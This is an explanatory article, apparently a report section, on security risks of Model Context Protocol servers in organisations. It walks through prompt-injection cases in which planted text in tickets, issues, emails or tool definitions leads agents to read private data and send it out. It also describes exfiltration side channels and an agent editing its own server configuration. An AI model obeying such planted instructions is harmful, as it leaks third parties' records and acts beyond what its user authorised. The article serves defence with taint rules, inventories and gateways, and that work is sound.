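| What the researchers examined | README files | Live remote servers | Live internet-facing servers |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 30.45% | 8.2% |
| Static keys or tokens | 53% | 29.00% | No separate figure |
| No authentication | No comparable figure | 40.55% | No separate figure |

The two live studies probably got different results because they chose their servers differently, so a single figure for "MCP servers with OAuth" would be misleading. A server without OAuth may still restrict access with a static token, although *Exposed by Design* found that these tokens were often predictable or even empty. In a wider set of 640 servers, the paper counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating system commands without authentication.

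Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. But one was a company's customer management system, which its owner had meant only for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

OAuth didn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. This result can't be generalized to all OAuth servers, because the study covered only those with dynamic client registration and had to leave out 316 protected by strict company access controls, which may have been among the safer ones. Still, 96.6 percent of the tested servers had flaws in dynamic client registration, which supports the project's decision to replace it. And 81 of the 119 passed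 requests on to another service with the user's permission, an arrangement that can create a confused deputy.

All these figures predate the July 2026 revision or appeared within weeks of it, so they can't show its effect. The two live studies also provide little evidence about servers that are reachable only from inside a company's own network.

### Why a valid token doesn't show what the user wanted

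Suppose the company has followed all the rules. Ticket 4812 contains a planted instruction to look up other customers, and the model writes a call for the record of a customer unrelated to the ticket. The client attaches the employee's token. The database server checks the issuer, audience, employee, application, scope and expiry time, finds nothing wrong and returns the record.

None of those fields describes the ticket or the employee's request. They show that she allowed SupportDesk to read customer records that morning. The call fits that permission whether it came from her request, a mistake by the model, a stranger's text or a thief with a copy of her token. The agent itself has become a confused deputy, because it uses the employee's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the ticket. Recording consent for each client doesn't help, because she approved this client. The same can happen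 when an agent with valid access to private GitHub repositories reads text that a stranger planted in a public one.

Enterprise-managed authorization has the same limit. According to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026), this authorization controls whether a user can connect a client to a server and with which scopes, but doesn't inspect what happens after the client has its token. Companies still need separate controls for individual actions.

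A server can narrow the gap by checking a call's arguments, because the specification lets it decide which scopes each request needs. The database server could accept `customers:read` for customers whose tickets are assigned to employee 207 and require a further scope for other customers. It would have to get the assignments from the ticket system, because a ticket number in the call comes from the model, which the planted text may have influenced. The stranger's request would then fail or send the employee back to a sign-in page, where she might notice that something is wrong. But being sent there often would tire her, as approval prompts do, and once she agrees, the new token may cover other customers' records from then on.

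Like the token, the log doesn't show what led to the call. It will show that employee 207 looked up a customer she had no reason to, and a manager might reasonably ask her why. To find out, the company needs the host's record of what she typed, what the agent had read before the call, and whether she approved this call or an older rule allowed it.

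## Which servers an organisation runs, and how they get there

The company can keep such records, review tool definitions and limit credentials only for servers it knows about. Its engineers chose the support agent's servers, but an employee who runs an agent on her own computer can add a server in a minute or two, often without asking anyone.

### What installing a local server means

Many desktop hosts keep their list of local servers in a configuration file. To run a translation server on her computer, the employee might paste in an entry like this from the publisher's website:

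```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "translate": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/translate-mcp"]
    }
  }
}
```

The entry contains a command for the host to run. `npx` fetches a package from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, and starts it. The `-y` option skips the prompt to confirm the download. When the host next starts its servers, it runs this command with the employee's permissions. The security firm Cantina describes the same mechanism in the official Python development kit, which takes a command and its arguments and starts a process on the user's machine.

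Without a sandbox, the translation program can read the employee's documents and any keys in other servers' entries as soon as it starts, before the model has read any tool definitions. Approval prompts don't prevent this, because they cover only calls that go through the host, and the program can open files without a tool call. The Model Context Protocol project warns that other programs on the same machine may also be able to reach a local server.

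The entry also has no version number. The developer rednakta points out in *Stop Installing MCP Servers on Your Laptop* that `npx` looks up the package name at npm, so a new release can reach the employee without anyone editing the file. Writing `@example/translate-mcp@1.4.2` would keep the package at that version, although its dependencies might still change.

Some hosts replace the pasting with an install button. SEP-1024, a Model Context Protocol proposal on local installation, describes clients that ran the embedded command without showing it to the user, and warns that people get used to running anything labelled "MCP server". den.dev's *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt* describes how Microsoft's code editor added a server to its configuration at one click, with no explanation beforehand, until Microsoft added a prompt. Such a prompt lets a programmer check the command,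 and gives a support employee, who probably can't check it, a chance to ask someone who can.

To use a remote server, she only enters a web address and perhaps signs in, but the operator controls the code:

| | Local, no version given | Local, version fixed | Another company's remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the code changes | The publisher | The employee or her company | The operator |
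| What the program can reach by default | Whatever her account can | Whatever her account can | What the agent sends and the accounts she connects |
| Whether her company can examine the running code | Usually | Usually | No |

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) illustrates the risk of remote servers with an incident at Asana, which makes project management software. In May 2025, a flaw in the separation between Asana's customers mixed data between organisations, affecting up to 1,000 of them. Those customers could not inspect or repair the faulty code.

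A company can also run a server on its own machine instead of on employees' laptops. Its engineers then pin the version, the program can't read anyone's documents folder, and no outside operator receives the calls. The NSA recommends local instances for private data, and a company-run machine serves the purpose of that advice better than a laptop does. This seems the best option for the support agent's database and email servers, though somebody has to maintain the machine.

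### The dispute over command execution

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) argues that the way hosts start local servers is itself a vulnerability, and that it affects the official development kits for every supported language. The kits run whatever command they receive, without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the kit reports an error, but only after the command has run.

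OX Security's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, a research application in which users could configure their own local server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, then traced the behaviour to the official kit it was built on. LangChain and Anthropic both said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic added that it didn't consider the report a valid vulnerability, because the attack needs a change to a file and the user can approve or deny that change. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local-server adapters, and said that developers are responsible for securing the code.

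The announcement gives OX Security's own figures of more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could enter. The downloads include programs whose developers wrote the command into the code, where no outsider can change it. Downloads also add up quickly. By July 2026, the official kits had close to half a billion a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project, so 150 million is less than ten days' worth. The announcement doesn't explain how it gets from 7,000 servers to 200,000 instances. A public MCP server also isn't vulnerable to this attack just because it is public, since the risk is in programs that launch local servers.

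OX Security's individual findings are better evidence. The company ran commands on six live platforms and lists vulnerabilities in ten products, nine of them critical. Three of the ten had a patch when the list appeared. The company counts ten CVEs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities), but it lists one twice, so there are only nine.

Anthropic's argument is mostly sound for desktop hosts. A host that offers local servers has to start programs, and the kit can't distinguish a translator from spyware when both arrive as an `npx` command. The Model Context Protocol project takes the same view in its security policy, noting that a malicious local server already has code execution "by virtue of being run".

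The argument fails when the person who fills in the configuration doesn't own the machine that runs the command. Suppose the company's website lets customers build their own agents and add servers through a form. If the form accepts a local server, a customer can enter any command, and it will run on the company's machine with access to whatever that machine can reach. The customer's permission isn't enough, because the machine belongs to the company.

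OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes applications with this problem. The interface of Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections, but the backend also accepted local ones. The researchers changed a request on its way to the platform and ran a command on the production servers. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, let people configure local servers without logging in. Its developers intended it for local use, but the researchers found more than 915 copies on the public internet. The researchers reported the problem in January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement in mid-March.

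These cases don't prove that the fault is in the kit. Every common programming language has a function that starts another program, and a developer who connects it to a web form creates the same vulnerability. But developers know that such a function runs commands, whereas a developer adding a "connect your own server" feature may think of the feature as a kind of network connection. One of OX Security's suggestions addresses this misunderstanding by having the kit refuse to start arbitrary commands unless the developer has set an option with "unsafe" in its name. Every desktop host would have to set the option too, so it wouldn't block attacks by itself, but a reviewer could search for it in a web application's code.

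The company's other suggestion, a list of permitted commands built into the kits, would offer only weak protection. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had such a list and also removed special characters, but OX Security got past it in one step by having a permitted launcher run something else. Many servers start through general-purpose launchers like `npx`, so a list of program names has to permit those launchers, which can run almost anything. The list would have to contain complete commands, including their arguments, and the maintainers of a kit can't know which ones a given company needs. The announcement is therefore wrong to claim that a single change to the kits would have "instantly protected" everyone downstream.

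One of the ten cases does involve a desktop program, the code editor Windsurf. A planted instruction led the agent to add a local server to the configuration file, and the editor started the server without showing the user the change. OX Security calls this a zero-click attack, although it began with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's website. Anthropic assumes in its reply that the user gets to approve the file change. That didn't happen here, but the defect was in Windsurf. An agent that can edit the list of programs its host will run can give itself new permissions, so a host should always ask the user before allowing such an edit.

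For web applications, the safest rule is never to let outsiders supply any part of the command. They can choose among complete commands that the developer has written, or connect only to remote servers. The reason, according to Archestra's vendor post *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, is that the local transport relies on there being one trusted caller, which stops being true once several users share a server.

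### A malicious package

Even if the employee enters exactly the command she meant to, the package may be hostile. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that `postmark-mcp`, a package on npm, was secretly copying its users' email. A developer with no connection to Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had published the package under Postmark's name. The first fifteen versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address outside the user's company.

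If the support agent had used this package as its email server, none of the checks described so far would have caught the copying, because the blind copy appeared only in the server's own code. The employee would have approved the right recipient and the right text. The tool definition did not need to change, so its fingerprint would still have matched, and the credential would have been valid.

A fixed version number would have kept the older code in place until someone upgraded. An engineer who compared the two versions before upgrading would have had a good chance of noticing a new email address in the function that sends email. This protection depends on someone making the comparison, and a company that automatically installs every update for security reasons will get hostile updates just as fast. Taking a package off npm doesn't remove it from computers that already have it.

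### What a registry listing verifies

Employees often find servers in an online catalogue. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official one, which was still a preview in mid-2026. It lists each server's name, description and where to get it, such as an npm package or a web address, but doesn't hold the code itself. Other catalogues copy these entries and may add their own ratings or checks.

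A publisher has to prove control of the domain `example.com` to use a name such as `com.example/translate`, and control of the matching GitHub account to use a name that begins with `io.github`. These rules would have stopped the impostor who published `postmark-mcp` from using a name based on Postmark's domain. He could still have listed the package under his own GitHub account with "postmark" in the second half of the name, and a hurried reader might not notice the difference.

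| What a user may want to know | What the official listing shows |
|---|---|
| Whether the publisher controls the account or domain in the name | Yes |
| Whether the publisher is the company whose service the tool uses | Only if the user recognises the domain |
| Whether anyone has scanned the code | No. The registry leaves scanning to package registries and other catalogues |
| Whether the server has known vulnerabilities | No. The maintainers don't remove servers for having them |
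| Whether the code does what the description promises | No |

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", but the maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work. A removed entry stays readable with the status "deleted", and each catalogue that copied it has to delete its copy. The project expects catalogues to fetch updates about once an hour, but one that updates less often may keep offering a malicious server after the official registry has removed it.

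OX Security submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious server to 11 registries, and 9 accepted it. This suggests that most of these registries don't examine code before listing it, but it doesn't show how many malicious servers they contain or how quickly they would remove one after a complaint. The company advises users to install only from official directories. That is reasonable protection against impostors, but the official registry's policy shows that it doesn't replace reading the code.

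The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers, including some that work with files, databases and web browsers, no longer have active maintainers. These servers may run well for years, but nobody will fix new vulnerabilities in them. The agency recommends choosing maintained projects and applying the strictest level of code review to newer ones. It also suggests using the MCP registry to make approved servers available internally. The official registry doesn't accept private servers, so a company has to run its own registry for those. If the company's registry follows the same published interface, hosts that support other registries can read it too.

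### Remote servers seen from outside

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) measured how much an outsider can find out about listed remote servers. Sohail tried all 29 remote servers in the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial catalogue that also hosts servers. The Smithery servers were 50 of the most used, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 that few people used.

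| | Official registry | Smithery |
|---|---|---|
| Servers tried | 29 | 150 |
| Reachable | 20 | 56 |
| Demanded a login before listing tools | 10 | 53 |
| Listed tools without a login | 7 | 0 |
| Failed after the first contact | 3 | 3 |

More than half of the listed servers were unreachable, which suggests that many publishers had abandoned them. The paper dates its data to June 2025, but the official registry only opened, as a preview, that September, so at least some of the data must be more recent.

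Of the 76 reachable servers, 65 had addresses on Cloudflare's network. Sohail measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of each company's squared market share. The index is 1 when one company has the whole market, and according to the paper, US antitrust guidelines treat values above 0.25 as highly concentrated. The index for these servers is 0.736, of which Cloudflare's 85.5 percent share contributes 0.731.

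The sample accounts for much of that number, because Smithery supplied 150 of the 179 servers and hosts all 56 of its reachable ones under one domain. If those 56 are all on Cloudflare's network, as the shared domain suggests, then only 9 of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry are on it. The index for those 20 would be 0.275, which is just above the threshold but based on very few servers. Cloudflare also relays traffic for websites that run elsewhere, so an address on its network doesn't show where the program runs. Still, a Cloudflare outage would cut many agents off from their tools at once.

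The "observer" in the study connects to a server from outside rather than intercepting its traffic. Before connecting, the observer can read only the catalogue entry. If the server allows anonymous access, the observer can then also read its tool definitions and scan them for planted instructions. Sohail could scan 7 of the 76 servers this way and found nothing suspicious, but seven servers are too few to support a conclusion about the rest.

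The paper describes this as a trade-off between security and observability, because requiring a login blocks scanners as well as strangers. The conflict is real for researchers and catalogue operators, but a company that plans to use a server can create a test account and read the definitions before any employee connects. Sohail recommends obtaining credentials first for this reason. The paper also proposes a public log in which publishers would record a signed copy of every version of their tool definitions, so that anyone could compare them without logging in. Such a log would expose a changed definition, but it wouldn't have exposed the line of code in `postmark-mcp`.

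In this study, 9 percent of the reachable servers were open to anyone, compared with about 41 percent in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, who searched the internet for servers instead of using catalogues. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the gap may mean that servers missing from the catalogues are less well protected.

### Servers the company doesn't know about

The Coalition for Secure AI calls unauthorised or unmonitored installations "shadow MCP servers". Most of them probably begin as attempts to save time. An employee pastes in a configuration entry, or connects her agent to an outside service by signing in with her work account. A developer starts a test server on the office network and forgets about it.

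An organisation can also install a server as part of another product. AI Engine, a WordPress add-on, included MCP functions, and a flaw in them let attackers gain higher privileges. The coalition reports that the flaw affected more than 100,000 sites before a patch in June 2025. An administrator who had installed the add-on for its other features might never have thought of the website as an MCP server.

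The NSA advises companies to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they use, with versions, patch history and known security problems. When someone reports a hostile package, the company can then look up which computers have it. The inventory should also include developers' tools, because CVE-2025-49596, the flaw in the MCP Inspector, affected developers' machines, which a list of production servers would leave out.

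The agency also recommends regular network scans for servers that require no login, have known flaws, run without approval or have unregulated internet connections. Because servers may change the port they listen on, it suggests comparing each scan with the previous one.

A scan can only find programs that listen on the network, and the local servers employees add to their desktop hosts normally don't. Another company's remote server doesn't appear in a scan of the office network either. The company therefore needs several sources for its inventory:

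| How the server got there | Network scan | Configuration files on computers | Sign-in and outgoing traffic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee added a local server | Usually misses it | Show the command | Only if it contacts outside services |
| A developer left a test server running | Finds it if it covers the right port | May show a connection to it | Usually miss it |
| An employee connected an outside service | Misses it | May show the address | Usually show the connection |
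| Another product contains a server | Finds it if it listens on the network | Usually miss it | May show unusual traffic |

Configuration files are the most useful source of information about local servers because they contain the exact command that starts each one. Many companies already manage employees' computers with software that can collect these files. The software has to look in the right place for each host. The files may contain keys, so the collected copies need protection.

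An administrator who removes an unapproved server should also revoke any tokens and replace any keys it had, because deleting its configuration entry leaves them valid. The employee still has customers who write in other languages, and if approval for a translation server takes three months, she will probably find another unapproved one. A short catalogue of approved servers, with fixed versions and a named person who handles requests, gives her a reason to ask first.

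## How combinations of tools expose institutional data

A company can have good reason to approve each server in its catalogue and still end up with an agent that leaks customer records, because an attacker may combine tools that are harmless separately. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore describe risk as a property of the session, which is one continuous run of the agent, including everything it has read so far and every tool it can call. Whether an email search tool is safe, for example, depends on what else the agent can do.

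### Three conditions for data theft

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

The support agent meets all three through permissions that look reasonable one at a time:

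| Permission | Why the company grants it | Condition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | The agent has to know what the customer wants | Untrusted content |
| Query the customer database | It has to check payments | Private data |
| Send email | It has to reply | A way to send data out |

Suppose ticket 4812 again contains the planted instruction to look up other customers and email their details to an outside address. The model reads the ticket, queries the database and writes the email. The ticket server returns the right ticket, the database server receives a valid token, and the email server sends a well-formed message. An engineer who reviewed each server separately would find no reason to reject any of them.

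The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these permissions, but the agent needs all three to do its job. If it couldn't send email, for example, the model might still look up the wrong customer, but the record would go no further than the employee's screen.

The planted instruction reaches the model in a tool result. The company can't review and pin tool results as it can tool definitions, because every ticket is new. The attacker only has to write something where the agent will read it, without publishing a server or persuading anyone to install one. Willison points out that an email tool is ideal for this, since anyone can write to the mailbox. The same tool can read private messages and send new ones, so a single email server can meet all three conditions.

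### Counting the parts of an attack

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for the three abilities in 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. They used a language model to sort the tools by their descriptions, checked its answers by hand and flagged 5,666 tools. They then tested these in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and confirmed 1,062 of them, which came from 370 servers and made up 8.7 percent of all the tools.

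| Ability | Tools | Servers with at least one such tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in text from outside | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The 8.7 percent is not a rate of faulty tools, because a tool that reads a file when asked is working properly. Only about nine of the 370 servers had more than one of the abilities, though the exact number is uncertain because the paper's breakdown adds up to 368 servers. A company that checked each server separately for a dangerous combination would therefore pass nearly all of them, and the combination would appear only when a host connected several servers.

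The count of two servers with all three abilities is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues used the same Gmail server to read a planted message in one test and to send stolen data in another. A mailbox also holds private data, so this server seems to have all three abilities. They also couldn't test many servers that require an account with an outside service, and some of those may be business products with broad access.

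To test whether the parts work together, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, nine of them with tools from different servers. They planted instructions on a web page or in an email, had the agent fetch the page or email as part of an ordinary request, and let it run every call without approval. They tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email leaked data in 8 of its 10 attempts. The chain that never leaked ended with a tool for creating folders in a record collection, which suggests that a model is less likely to link tools that have little to do with one another.

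The leak rate also depended on the model. In a separate test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 attempts each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75. But the test used only three wordings of the attack, and even for those, 75 attempts without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 4 percent.

### GitHub, WhatsApp and a support desk

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server. Their test account had one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing planted instructions. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, the model read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the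 public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The user asked about one public repository, but the agent had access to all of them. The NSA blames this blanket access, which let the tools read from private repositories and write to public ones. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, so the attack also required the user to have chosen "Always allow" or stopped reading the prompts.

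According to Invariant Labs, GitHub can't fix the problem by patching its server, because the flaw isn't in the server's code. The company recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and it published a rule that limits each session to one repository. Under that rule, the host would have blocked the first attempt to read a private repository. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules, but this one is simple enough for others to write. The drawback is that a programmer who wants to compare two repositories needs an exception.

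In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected a trusted WhatsApp server and a hostile server to the same agent. A tool definition from the hostile server led the model to read the user's message history and send it out through the WhatsApp server. The agent's WhatsApp permission was too broad because it allowed the agent to read old conversations and send new messages in the same session. Disconnecting the hostile server stops this version of the attack. But *WhatsApp MCP exploited* (2025), a developer's account of the same research, describes another version that plants the text in an ordinary incoming message, so the attacker doesn't need a server. Harvey (2026), in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk*, reports a similar demonstration by SafeBreach Labs, in which Google's assistant Gemini followed instructions hidden in a message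 notification.

Researchers also carried out an attack much like the ticket example on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for support desks and software teams. As Willison describes it, an outsider files a support ticket with a planted instruction, and an employee asks an agent to work on it. The agent then copies internal data into a reply on the same ticket, so the outsider can read it without anything being sent to a suspicious address. Willison couldn't tell whether Atlassian had changed anything, and doubted that it could do much. In a note to its customers, Atlassian calls using MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action" and suggests precautions.

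These attacks were all demonstrations. The NSA lists the GitHub and WhatsApp cases as real-world security issues, but researchers staged both, using real software. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals use them. The `postmark-mcp` package did copy real users' email, but it didn't need to combine tools to do so. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". That is weak evidence of safety, because a leak through valid calls may leave nothing unusual in a company's logs.

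### The Asana exposure

Asana's MCP server mixed data between real customer organisations, although nobody attacked them. Asana released the server on 1 May 2025 and discovered the flaw on 4 June. *NewsBites* (2025), a SANS security newsletter, attributes the flaw to incomplete access control. Users could receive the kinds of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers as well as their own employer.

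Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, project information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June. It also reset every connection, so each customer had to decide whether to reconnect.

The exposure was confirmed, but UpGuard (2025), a security company, found no indication that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. The incident didn't depend on Willison's three conditions, since nobody had planted an instruction and an ordinary request could return the wrong data. Customers couldn't have prevented this with rules about what their agents may send.

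### Marking a session as tainted

Against planted instructions, a host can use a rule that doesn't require it to recognise them. It marks the session as tainted as soon as the agent reads text that an outsider could have written. From then on, it restricts calls that could send data out. A commenter on Willison's newsletter, whom the Model Context Protocol maintainers quote, proposed blocking such calls in a tainted session or requiring a person's explicit approval. A version for the support agent could look like this:

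```text
after every tool result:
    if the tool can return text written by outsiders:
        session.tainted = true
    if the tool can return private records:
        session.private = true

before every tool call:
    if session.tainted and session.private
       and the tool can send data out:
        ask a person, or refuse if nobody is available
    otherwise:
        apply the usual approval rules
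```

With the hostile version of ticket 4812, the host would make these decisions:

| Call the model requests | Tainted before the call? | Private data read before the call? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 4812 | No | No | Usual rules |
| Look up the customer's payments | Yes | No | Usual rules |
| Look up another customer | Yes | Yes | Usual rules |
| Email an outside address | Yes | Yes | A person has to approve |

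The host stops the email even if the planted sentence is in a language that no filter covers. The session stays marked as tainted until it ends, because nobody can establish whether the ticket influenced a later call. This happens even when the ticket is harmless.

Under the simple rule, the employee would have to approve almost every email, because the agent reads a ticket and a payment record before almost every reply. She would probably stop reading the emails she approves. The host can avoid many of these prompts by recording whose data the agent has read during the session. If the agent has read only one customer's records and the email goes to that customer's address on file, the host can send it without asking. In the hostile case, the agent has read two customers' records, so the host asks for approval.

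The host should ask even when the email goes to the person who filed the ticket. The Atlassian demonstration shows that this person may be the attacker. A rule that flags only unfamiliar recipients would let them receive another customer's payment data in an ordinary reply. The host also has to take the customer's address from the database, because the ticket's author may have given a different one.

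The company should make the final decision, for its own setup, about which tools return outsiders' text, which return private data and which can send data out. It can use a server's annotations as one input.

### Unexpected ways to send data

Tools that can send data are easy to overlook because many contact an outside address as a side effect. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes three demonstrations from 2026 in which the vendor had restricted sending but researchers found another way to get data out. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* explains a similar weakness in an older Slack server from Anthropic, which the company no longer maintains.

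| Product | What the agent was allowed to do | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Slack server | Post in a private channel | Slack contacted an outside site to create a link preview |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Contact only approved domains | Anthropic's own service was on the list, so the agent could upload files there to an attacker's account |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Email the user's own inbox without approval | The message loaded images from an outside site when the user opened it |
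| Claude's chat application, July 2026 | Open links on pages it had already fetched | The agent's choice of links revealed the data piece by piece |

Anthropic closed the last of these by no longer letting the agent follow links from fetched pages. In all four cases, a company might have classified the tool as unable to send data to outsiders, and the tainting rule would then have allowed the call. It is safer to classify every tool that can cause a request to an outside address as a sending tool, even if it only reads web pages.

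A host can also block sending whether or not a session is tainted. For example, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The support agent then couldn't search the web after opening a customer's record, even if no ticket contained malicious instructions. This rule blocks more useful work, but it also guards against leaks that the model causes by mistake.

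In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode to personal accounts. The mode limits outgoing network requests but doesn't stop planted instructions from influencing an answer. OpenAI's head of security said that it wasn't meant for everyone and that it reduced functionality somewhat. Willison welcomes the mode because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't fully protect users against a determined attacker, which seems right, since the mode would otherwise add little.

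Limits on sending data don't stop the agent from doing damage inside the company. A planted instruction could lead it to issue a refund, delete a record or change an address. The host should therefore also require approval for these calls in a tainted session.

The mark sometimes has to outlast the session too. Suppose the agent copies the planted text from a ticket into a note in the customer database. The next day, another session reads the note, and because the company considers the database an internal source, the host leaves that session unmarked. The host can prevent this by storing the mark with the note, or by treating every note an agent wrote in a tainted session as untrusted.

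### Tracking data within a session

Marking the whole session is crude, because one sentence from a stranger restricts everything that follows. Labeling each piece of data with its origin and deciding which calls it may influence would be more precise, but this doesn't work well in the usual kind of agent. One model reads everything in one context, so any word it writes may depend on any word it has read. The host would have to attach every label in the context to every call, which has the same effect as marking the session.

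To do better, a developer has to keep the untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. For ticket 4812, the work could proceed like this:

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a fixed plan to read the ticket, look up the payments of the customer who owns it, draft a reply and send it to that customer's address on file.
2. Ordinary software carries out the plan and stores the ticket text as a labelled value. The planning model never reads it.
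3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and drafts the reply from the ticket and the payment records.
4. Before sending, the software compares the labels on the draft with the company's policy for that recipient.

The planted sentence may still spoil the wording of the reply, but it can't add a database query or change the recipient, because the software takes the queries and the recipient from the plan. CaMeL and FIDES are research systems that track data flow to enforce such rules.

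The design is less useful for tasks that nobody can plan before reading the ticket. The employee's "Please check and reply" leaves open whether the customer wants a refund, a new invoice or an explanation. A developer can recover some of the lost usefulness by letting the model without tools choose from a short list, such as "duplicate charge", "missing invoice" or "other". The planning model can safely receive one of these three values because none of them can contain an instruction. An attacker might still make the model choose the wrong value, but couldn't introduce a new kind of action. Requests under "other" would go to an employee.

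This suits a company that builds its own agent for a known set of tasks. Willison thinks such designs help application developers but not users who combine tools themselves, since those users don't control how the host passes text to the model. Those users have to avoid combining all three conditions in one session. The NSA's advice to group tools by the sensitivity of their data serves the same purpose for institutions. Tools for public information can share an agent, while health, financial and other regulated records get separate servers and tighter access.

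### What an institution stands to lose

For an individual, an attack like the GitHub demonstration would mean an embarrassing disclosure. But an institution holds records about other people, who usually haven't chosen the agent and may not know it exists. An agent at a hospital, bank or law firm may be able to reach thousands of files with one employee's permissions, so a single planted instruction could expose people unconnected to the task.

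Many institutions also have to keep clients' information separate. A law firm may represent two competitors, and an accountant may know the unpublished results of several companies. If an employee works on two clients' files in one long session, details from one client's file may appear in a document for the other, even without an attacker or an outside recipient. The NSA warns that overlapping contexts can leak or blend between tasks, and that MCP servers often don't isolate tasks or data. Invariant Labs' rule could be adapted to allow only one client per session, with the host clearing the context before it opens another client's files.

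The Asana incident also created work for the customers who received other people's data. Asana asked them to look through what they had recently accessed and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This is harder when an agent has accessed the data, because the model may have used a stranger's project details in a summary, and an employee may have pasted that summary into a report. SANS therefore advised customers to check AI-generated answers as well as access logs.

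Organisations' legal duties still apply when an agent makes the calls. Data protection laws in many countries require organisations to secure personal data and to report certain breaches to a regulator or to the people affected. In June 2025, the UK regulator fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million for inadequate security after attackers obtained the data of nearly 160,000 UK residents. The case did not involve agents, but the regulator penalised the company for missing safeguards even though criminals carried out the attack. If a company's agent emailed customer records to a stranger, the company could likewise face questions about why the agent was able to do so.

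To answer them, the company has to reconstruct which records the agent read, which of them it sent, who received them and which text led to the calls. This is slow even without agents. McLaren Health Care, an American hospital group, detected a ransomware attack in August 2024 and didn't finish establishing who was affected until May 2025. After the Asana incident, customers had to request logs from Asana to find out whether their users' data might have reached others.

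The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and storing hashes of the results where feasible. A hash can confirm that a saved ticket is the one the agent read, but an investigator can't use it to recover the text of a ticket that the attacker has since edited or deleted. The company therefore has to keep the results themselves for some time, along with a record of which result tainted the session. This archive will contain copies of customer data from many sources, so it needs access limits at least as strict as those on the database.

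## How a gateway intercepts and checks a tool call

By default, an MCP client and server communicate directly, and nobody inspects their messages unless the host or the organisation adds a check. A gateway is a program that an organisation places between agents and servers to add such checks. It can authenticate callers, hide tools, inspect or change messages and keep a log, whereas a plain proxy only forwards messages.

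An administrator installs a gateway by replacing the server's address in the host's settings with the gateway's. The client's encrypted connection then ends at the gateway, which decrypts each message and opens a second encrypted connection to the server. The company therefore has to trust the gateway too. The gateway is also a valuable target for attackers, because every ticket, customer record and email the agent handles passes through it.

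Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification from the team behind the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a gateway in detail. Agentgateway, an open-source project hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, is a working gateway with public documentation.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the support agent has read ticket 4812, and the model asks for the customer's record with a tool called `get_customer`. A gateway in front of the customer database could handle the call like this:

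1. It checks the token that the client sent and establishes that the caller is employee 207, using SupportDesk.
2. It checks that she may use the tool. When the client fetched the tool list earlier, the database server also offered `update_customer` and `delete_customer`, and the gateway removed both. It still checks the name on every call, because a client may hold an old list or ask for a tool that was never on it.
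3. It validates the arguments. Here `customer_id` has to be a string of five digits.
4. It applies the company's policy to this particular call. Employees may open a record only if they are handling that customer's ticket.
5. It exchanges the employee's token for one that the database server accepts.
6. It forwards the call.
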